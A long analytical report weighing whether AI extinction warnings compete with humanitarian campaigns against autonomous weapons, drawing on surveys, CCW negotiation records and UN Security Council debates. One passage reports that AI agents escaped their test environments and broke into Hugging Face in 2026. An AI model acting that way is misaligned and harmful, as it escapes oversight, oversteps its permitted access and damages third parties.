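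These are the main effects of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on each scale:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
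| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and that many tests will produce some false alarms, so they adjusted their p-values upwards.

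The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe on the five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly rose slightly or did not change. In Study 1, existential concern rose by 0.28 and immediate concern by 0.18, so the crowding-out rate was −0.18 ÷ 0.28, or about −0.6. The rate is negative because immediate concern rose along with existential concern. Both also rose in Study 3, but the increase in immediate concern could easily be due to chance.

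The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which fits the distraction argument and only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from Study 3's unadjusted p-value (0.45) puts the true effect between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely, at least among the Americans it surveyed. Study 2's result may have been a fluke. But half of its participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might matter, and a second British experiment would help to show whether the drop was real.

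Across the groups in Study 3, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, which reports no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Hoes was also more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The data support her statement better than they support the title.

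### Ratings, budgets and war

A participant can give every danger ten out of ten, while an editor with one free page or a ministry with one free diplomat has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The experiments are good evidence that fear of extinction does not make ordinary readers indifferent to other harms, but the participants were members of the public recruited online, not officials, funders or diplomats.

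Five headlines are also much less exposure than three years of news. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) comes closer to testing longer exposure. It surveyed people before and after a book talk on 11 March 2026, asking how large they thought the existential risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. Such a survey can show whether people changed their minds about extinction, but not whether they became less concerned about other harms. It also covers only people who chose to attend.

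None of the 19 outcomes Hoes and Gilardi list, which include support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, is specifically about weapons or civilians in wartime. This is the most important gap for the question here. The immediate harms they discuss are mostly ones that participants could suffer themselves, such as losing a job or reading false news. For most Americans and Britons, a drone strike abroad is remote and involves other people's deaths, so it may compete more directly with extinction for the same kind of worry. This is a guess, but the experiments don't rule it out.

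### Messages that might move people to act

One later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose between messages about AI. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The team, led from the Seismic Foundation, wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A theme's score depends on how often people picked its messages as most compelling rather than least.

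Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

Weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic risk, so the poor result was specific to messages about extinction. None of the six themes covered autonomous weapons or the laws of war, so the test can't show how a humanitarian message would have done. The scores are also relative, so a message that came last may still have persuaded some people, and the researchers did not check whether anyone went on to sign anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its average, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health.

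The authors have a stake in the subject because they want the public to press governments for AI regulation and regard extinction as a real danger. They propose campaigning on jobs and children to create political demand for rules that would also reduce the most severe risks. They had little reason to want existential risk to come last in their test, but much of the paper before the test argues that it would. If catastrophic-risk groups take this advice, the campaign against autonomous weapons may compete more with stories about lost jobs and children's chatbots than with stories about extinction.

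### Searches and grants after the 2023 warnings

The risk of extinction from AI suddenly became front-page news in the spring of 2023, with FLI's pause letter in March and the Center for AI Safety's short statement on the risk in May. If such warnings distract, interest in other harms should have dipped soon afterwards. In late 2023, a writer who works in AI governance and leans towards the catastrophic-risk side looked for that dip in Google searches, social media followings and grants.

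Interest in most topics did not fall after the warnings. The analysis compared the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings with the months after them, and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a series usually varies. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by 0.5, for AI ethics by 1.0 and for copyright by 1.3. Several prominent critics of AI companies gained followers faster than before. But searches for "lethal autonomous weapons", the only humanitarian topic on the list, fell by 0.5, as would be expected if the warnings were a distraction.

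The author also used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of the warnings from that of general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.1 in searches for autonomous weapons, but the plausible range ran from −0.16 to 0.30, which includes no effect. Searches for copyright showed the clearest fall, at −0.3, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which the author conceded is probably false. The fall in searches for autonomous weapons therefore has no good explanation. It might be crowding out, though the model doesn't support that, or noise in a phrase that few people type.

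Trippenbach and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the warnings diverted many searches. They report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

Grants to groups working on present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute went from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

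These figures come from the first few months after the warnings, and foundations often decide on grants long before announcing them. None of the money listed went to campaigns on autonomous weapons. A better test would follow foundations that fund both weapons campaigns and work on catastrophic risk, because only they can move money directly from one to the other.

The author eventually decided that the dispute was a side issue, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would stop arguing about distraction. That may be true of critics who think the risk of extinction is imaginary. The argument is less convincing for autonomous weapons, because a donor who fully believes in both dangers may still have only one grant to give.

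### Fear of extinction and political priorities

Many people now tell pollsters that AI could end humanity, but few treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. About 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A worry that takes up so little of voters' political attention cannot distract them much from other issues. The poll also gives little reason to hope that fear of extinction will bring voters to the weapons campaign.

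In September 2026, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. That share might have fallen if fear of extinction were replacing everyday worries, though other bad news about AI could have kept it high. Asked which danger worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents.

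Specialists do not seem to have settled on extinction as their main worry either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. The leading category combines weapons and hacking, so it is unclear how many experts had the laws of war in mind.

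### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons had broad public sympathy well before the extinction warnings. Human Rights Watch (2019) published an Ipsos poll from December 2018 in which 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed such weapons and 22 per cent supported them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, commissioned the poll.

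American polls from 2026 find strong support for human control over force, though the level depends on the wording. Fox News found during the Iran war that nearly two-thirds of voters were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, and that 93 per cent wanted a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people. The *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), a Morning Consult poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 73 per cent wanted a human operator to approve lethal force and 15 per cent were unsure.

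Support for restraint weakens when people think about rivals. Gallup found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. But 53 per cent supported it if other countries built them first, which is the situation most governments believe they are in.

Arguments about control may still help the humanitarian side. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, tested arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 74 and 81 per cent of respondents found the arguments in favour convincing, including the risk that the weapons could get out of control. But between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties, so many respondents evidently found both sides convincing.

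A larger survey gives some reason to doubt that people who fear AI will oppose its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain.

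Contrary to their expectations, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more willing to accept these uses, after allowing for how beneficial people thought AI was and how readily they accepted military force. On the seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, and the link was also positive for the fully autonomous system alone. The risk questions covered job losses, manipulation of voters and loss of control over people's lives as well as threats to humanity, so the result isn't about fear of extinction alone. Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to the autonomous system but made almost no difference to support for military AI overall.

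Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want their own army to be without it. Another explanation they offer is that some respondents regard AI as important, for good and ill. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, extinction warnings could hurt the weapons campaign by making military AI look necessary, even if they took no attention from the campaign. An experiment could test this by showing some participants the existential-risk headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used, then asking all participants whether they support a ban on autonomous weapons.

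## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The many drafts, statements and votes from these talks show how governments argue when they write rules for military AI, while surveys of public opinion show little about this. If warnings of AI catastrophe had displaced arguments based on the laws of war, or strengthened them, these records should contain some sign of it.

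### How IHL became the working language

Holding the talks under the CCW settled much of their vocabulary in advance, because states created the convention to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, both of which are concerns of IHL. In 2023 the convention's parties told their expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The elements were the possible contents of an agreement, and the parties left open whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing that the Government of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The mandate also asked for legal, military and technological expertise, so it did not exclude AI researchers.

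In den Bosch collected the elements in a running draft called the rolling text. Bruun and colleagues list its five parts: a description of the weapons, how IHL applies to them, what to prohibit or regulate, other measures to ensure compliance with IHL, and accountability. None is about arms races, escalation between great powers, or AI that escapes human control.

Support has grown for a two-tier structure in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL and restrict all others. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier. Opponents can also point out that IHL already makes it unlawful to use the weapons in the first tier, so the prohibition may add less than it seems to. Its value would lie in getting governments to agree on which weapons it covers.

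The number of people a weapon could kill matters little under this two-tier structure. FLI's imagined swarm of cheap drones would fail the test if it killed civilians, but so would a single drone that could not distinguish civilians from soldiers. A swarm that reliably attacked only enemy combatants could in principle pass, however many it killed. The structure therefore covers some weapons that worry catastrophic-risk advocates, but not because they could kill on a mass scale.

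### What counts as an autonomous weapon

China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description. Most other states wanted to delete it, arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and that the word might exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. As a compromise, the ICRC suggested a sentence saying that weapons without lethal effects were not excluded. Israel and the United States supported this at first.

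The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, analyses the agreed description, which covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Most states had opposed including "identify" and a reference to death, but the governments that wanted them prevailed because the consensus rule gives more bargaining power to a minority that can accept having no text than to a majority that wants one.

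In another respect the description became broader. The CCW GGE LAWS draft of December 2025 referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which Sari takes to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. On that reading, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that components operate "together". In den Bosch said that the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this, because armed forces increasingly link sensors, analytical software and weapons in networks whose parts change roles from one strike to the next. Under the new wording, software might count as part of a weapon merely because it can contribute to a strike.

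If so, governments may have to review that software under Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. A general-purpose AI model that sorted sensor data for such a network might then face a legal review. This is the most direct route from the Geneva text to frontier AI, though apparently an unplanned one. The review would cover whether the weapon could comply with IHL, but not whether the model's developers could still correct it. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

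### "Context-appropriate human control and judgment"

Some states have long held that IHL requires "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Others replied that the right amount of human involvement depends on the circumstances, since a gun defending a ship at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. By 2025 most states had accepted a compromise that In den Bosch proposed, "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

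They then disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that IHL already implicitly requires such control. The United States considers it useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but not a legal requirement. If tests showed that an autonomous drone mistook civilian trucks for military ones less often than pilots do, an army could, on the American view, cite them as evidence of compliance and reduce human supervision. On the Austrian view, it would still need a person exercising control, however good the results. India and Israel worried that the phrase might be read as requiring human control at every stage from design to use.

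In September 2026, In den Bosch listed the agreed elements for delegates at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These elements include human control and judgment "to ensure compliance" with the law of armed conflict. That description fits either view, which may be why everyone could accept it.

The elements also require that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. This requirement is the part of the text closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, recorded complaints in January 2026 that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. That would have suited both causes, but the usual reason given in Geneva for requiring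 predictability is that a commander must be able to judge an attack in advance.

Delegations reached consensus on the September report, but their agreement was weak. Austria welcomed the report but was disappointed by it. Its delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye joined the consensus only on a stated understanding about the elements.

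### Opponents also argue from IHL

Russia's statement at the September meeting used almost the same vocabulary as Austria's. The Russian delegate said that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI and he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm their use causes, in IHL's terms. He called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions at the November conference.

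Whether autonomous weapons protect civilians depends on how armies use them as well as on how accurate they are. A more accurate weapon could spare people whom a tired or frightened soldier would kill, but commanders may order more strikes if the weapon is also cheap and safe for its users. Suppose, for illustration, that crewed aircraft kill 10 civilians in every 100 strikes and autonomous drones kill 6. If commanders order 200 drone strikes where they would have ordered 100 crewed ones, civilian deaths rise from 10 to 12.

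Russia's position on human control has a different weakness. If control matters for compliance but each government chooses its form, governments have no agreed standard for judging whether another country's army exercises enough of it. This is why the treaty's supporters want a common standard. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

Relying on IHL also has a disadvantage for the campaign. When advocates base their case on distinction and proportionality, opponents can accept those principles and still deny that the world needs new rules. An argument from catastrophic risk would be harder to answer that way, since few existing international rules deal with AI that its developers cannot correct. But a government could just as easily reply that the subject lies outside the CCW.

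### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with Austria leading the sponsors.

| Year | Where states voted | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

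The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes some weeks before the full Assembly, often with different states absent. The 2026 figure is therefore best compared with the committee's 2025 vote, in which Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states in favour. Support rose by seven states even though the request became stronger. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

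In 2025 Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, and China abstained. Israel had abstained in 2024, so it moved towards opposition in the same year as the United States. Bruun and colleagues mention the new American administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to particular wording as likely reasons for the two changes, but not concern about superhuman AI. The United States also voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general the same day, which suggests a wider turn away from UN rules on the subject. In the 2026 committee vote, all the states that had voted no in 2025 except Burundi did so again.

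Fewer governments are ready to negotiate a binding treaty than the large majorities suggest. An "instrument" can be voluntary, and a yes vote in New York commits a government to very little.

### What New York allowed that Geneva did not

On 12 and 13 May 2025, 96 states met at UN headquarters in New York for informal consultations that the General Assembly had ordered in its 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. All UN members have missions in New York, but some have none in Geneva. Assembly decisions also do not need consensus.

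The New York talks also had a wider scope. Discussion in Geneva centres on IHL, which applies only in armed conflict. If police flew an armed autonomous drone over a protest in peacetime, IHL would not apply, though human rights law would. In New York, states could discuss such cases, as well as the danger that armed groups and other non-state actors would acquire the weapons. This danger is close to FLI's fear that one person with enough money could order a massacre.

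So governments may have such fears even though the Geneva draft does not mention them. The CCW gave states little room to raise them, and when states met under broader terms, some raised concerns outside IHL. But the consultations did not lead to negotiations. Most states still preferred the CCW and saw the New York talks as a complement to it, and the 2025 resolution encouraged further exchanges without scheduling any. Bruun and colleagues think governments were waiting to see what the Geneva talks would produce in 2026.

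### How the 2026 Review Conference reached "elaborate"

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the conference. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) reports that the number passed 70 during a single week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among these states.

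In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 30 days, split equally between 2027 and 2028. The expert group had also spent 30 days on its elements. Belgium warned that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

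The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia promptly blocked its agenda. In a video message, Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). On Wednesday the ICRC pressed governments to secure human control over force without delay (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Around the same time, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

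The hour-by-hour account of what followed comes from Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. He describes these changes to the proposed mandate:

| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in square brackets, the mark of disagreement; "consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate" |
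| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing IHL |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

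By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had already conceded that the text would not promise a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which Guterres had used. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Both expressions were gone from the text by 3:30.

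The American role in those last hours is less clear. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in his headline and says both weakened the text during the week, but the final objections he reports are Russian. The majority had dropped the binding protocol to win over both countries, so a change of mind in Russia alone might not have restored it.

The adopted mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist agree with Løvold that states made no commitment to binding rules. The states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is complete. The expert group is to recommend one or the other, and any state can then use its veto again.

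In 2021 the parties asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations (2022) document, so "elaborate", the verb that replaced "negotiate", had already appeared in a mandate five years earlier. What the group must produce has advanced from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", and it had a point on procedure. But Russia and the United States prevailed on the question that mattered most to the majority, whether states would negotiate binding prohibitions.

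### Catastrophic risk in the UN record

In its 2023 resolution, the General Assembly warned that autonomous weapons could lead to an arms race, lower the threshold for conflict and spread to non-state actors. It asked Guterres to collect governments' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns the weapons raise. His 2024 report used submissions from 73 states. A similar exercise on military AI in general drew only 31 submissions a year later, and Bruun and colleagues infer that governments had better-developed positions on autonomous weapons.

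Fears about arms races and escalation have thus accompanied the legal case for years without replacing it. But these are traditional arms-control concerns, and they apply to simple machines as much as to AI that might escape human control. Someone searching UN records for "escalation" would find many statements supporting FLI's worries about great-power war, and far fewer supporting its worries about superhuman AI.

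These security arguments were scarce when governments discussed the next mandate. After In den Bosch presented his report in September 2026, the first four countries to respond were Russia, the United Kingdom, Austria and China. Russia and the United Kingdom referred to IHL by name, Austria asked for legal clarity, and China spoke briefly about developing rules for new technologies. Austria also mentioned the weapons' effect on peace and security, but none of the four mentioned arms races, escalation, mass destruction or loss of control over advanced AI. Four short statements about procedure are a small sample, but they include one from a leading advocate of a treaty and one from its most persistent opponent.

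Outside the negotiations, humanitarian and existential-risk language mixed more freely. The Associated Press reports that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups presented autonomous weapons as an existential question. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". In October, FLI had published a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty. After the conference, FLI's Max Tegmark complained that talks continued "while these weapons enable atrocities". He was using humanitarian language to support a humanitarian demand, which is some evidence of an alliance. But there is little sign that FLI's own concerns changed what states wrote.

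### Rivalry or veto

Rivalry between the causes could explain the result in Geneva only if talk of catastrophe had reduced support for a treaty or given its opponents a reason to refuse. Support grew during 2025 and 2026, when warnings about advanced AI were frequent. It might have grown faster without those warnings, but a few more supporters would not have removed Russia's veto.

The opponents' stated reasons also have little to do with the warnings. Russia said its view that existing law suffices had not changed. It had also obstructed the CCW over other matters, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the conference restricted observers, so states had to meet informally. Varella, who writes for a group that favours a treaty, says Russia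 had tried similar tactics before. This conduct fits a government that wants to slow the talks whatever arguments the other side makes.

The consensus rule allowed a few states to prevail but does not explain their motives. Associated Press attributes their resistance to a wish for more freedom to develop high-tech weapons. Warnings about powerful AI could conceivably strengthen that wish by persuading generals that AI will decide future wars, which would harm the humanitarian cause. The Geneva statements contain no direct evidence of this, though governments seldom give such reasons in public. The war in Ukraine is a simpler explanation for the appeal of these weapons.

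On this evidence, catastrophic-risk arguments barely affected the legal case in Geneva, and the veto explains the outcome much better than competition among advocates. Supporters of a treaty could still take it to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as states did with landmines and cluster munitions. In either setting, a majority could prohibit weapons without Russian or American consent, though neither country would have to join. It could also write rules on mass-casualty attacks or the spread of weapons to armed groups, which fitted poorly into the Geneva draft. Some governments might hesitate to add these rules because they have so far agreed only on IHL.

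## UN debates on AI beyond autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks cover one class of weapon, so superhuman AI may be nearly absent from them only because it falls outside their remit. The UN Security Council has the broader responsibility of maintaining international peace and security, so its fifteen members can discuss a drone strike, a cyberattack by an AI agent and a virus designed with AI's help in the same meeting. Their debates show which dangers governments choose to mention when the agenda allows both humanitarian and catastrophic risks.

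### The Security Council's meetings on AI

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the Council. China did not want the technology to become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

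The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired it, and the outside experts were Yann LeCun, then of Meta, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. In September 2025 South Korea made AI the main event of its presidency, and Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave briefings.

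The Security Council meeting that France chaired on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Bengio returned, this time with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI spreads expertise that people can use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

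The Security Council meeting followed a summer of incidents. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, whose own timeline records about 17,600 actions over five days. Bengio told ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

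Advocates who fear losing control of AI have usually lacked victims who could testify, unlike campaigners against nuclear weapons. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, came closer to being such a witness than any earlier briefer. The comparison is limited because the agents damaged a company's security and killed nobody.

The company heads spoke about humanity in very general terms. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, an Associated Press report (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. The article quotes none of the briefers on autonomous weapons, but cites others on the subject, including Guterres, who had warned of "killer robots"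 the day before, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who told the General Assembly that AI might soon decide what happens on the battlefield.

None of the outside experts at these four meetings came from the ICRC or Stop Killer Robots. Guterres and governments made the case based on civilian harm, while Bengio spoke twice for the catastrophic-risk side. This could be a mild form of crowding out, since a meeting has room for only a few briefers. But each president of the Council chooses the briefers, and a government that wants to understand a new technology will naturally invite people who build or study it.

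It is also hard to show that the French meeting took Council time away from the laws of war, because the presidency changes every month and France might otherwise have chosen a subject unrelated to AI. Two months later, on 24 November, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change, and autonomous weapons were back on the agenda. Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). A new informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security had first met on 18 November, while diplomats in Geneva were arguing over the weapons mandate.

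### Who named which danger in September 2025

The 2025 debate is the best for comparing the two framings because its topic was broad and all fifteen members spoke. The table sorts the members and the three briefers by what they said in the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript.

The first row covers speakers who named IHL or warned of AI-enabled threats to civilians in conflict, but not those who made only general appeals to "international law". The second row covers those who wanted states to prohibit, reject or prevent weapons that operate without human control. The third covers AI's role in nuclear command or in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The fourth covers warnings that AI itself could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.

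| Danger or demand | Briefers | Council members | Total of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHL or civilian harm | None | Denmark, France, Guyana, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia | 6 |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Guterres | China, Pakistan, Panama | 4 |
| Nuclear decisions | Guterres | Pakistan, Sierra Leone | 3 |
| Loss of control or existential danger | Bengio | Russia, Slovenia, South Korea | 4 |
| None of these | Choi | Algeria, Greece, Somalia, United Kingdom, United States | 6 |

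Nine speakers appear in at least one of the first two rows, which together represent the humanitarian case. Of these, only Slovenia also appears in the fourth row. Its president, Nataša Pirc Musar, called AI an existential threat as well as a great opportunity, but she spent much more of her speech on war. She said that algorithms have no conscience and that nobody can beg them for mercy. She also linked the unreliability of language models to weapons, predicting that nothing good would come of a weapon whose AI "hallucinates", or produces false output.

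The count depends on how strictly one reads the speeches. China wanted AI to remain under human control, and Panama listed "effective human control" among the principles for governing it, but neither described what would happen if people lost control. Counting them in the fourth row would raise the number of speakers who mentioned both kinds of danger from one to three.

If nine of 18 speakers raise one subject and four raise another, unrelated subject, about two would be expected to raise both by chance (9 × 4 ÷ 18). Under the strict count, one speaker did. Adding China and Panama raises both the expected number and the actual number to three. Speakers who raised the laws of war were therefore about as likely as anyone else to raise loss of control. A group this small could hide a real link in either direction, but the speeches fit separation better than a strong alliance or a strong rivalry.

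Some of the six speakers in the last row did discuss AI's dangers. Britain's David Lammy warned of novel chemical and biological weapons and said that superintelligence was on the horizon. Algeria wanted rules to ensure that a human makes any decision to use lethal force, but did not ask for a ban on particular weapons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called the preoccupation with "so-called existential risk" a danger to progress.

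Russia's delegate said that a race to expand an "unknown and uncontrolled technology" could pose an existential risk to humanity's future, but argued that the Security Council was the wrong place to deal with it. A government can evidently accept much of the catastrophic-risk description of AI without accepting the remedy. Russia takes a similar position in Geneva, where it accepts IHL but refuses new rules based on it.

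Official summaries can make the two causes look closer than they were. The UN press summary of the debate, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, opens with the statement that the misuse or weaponisation of AI, especially by militaries, could pose an existential threat to humanity. Few speakers combined the two framings in this way. The summary also omits the passages in which Russia and Slovenia used the word "existential", so a researcher who relied on it would overestimate the agreement and miss two of the countries that contributed to it.

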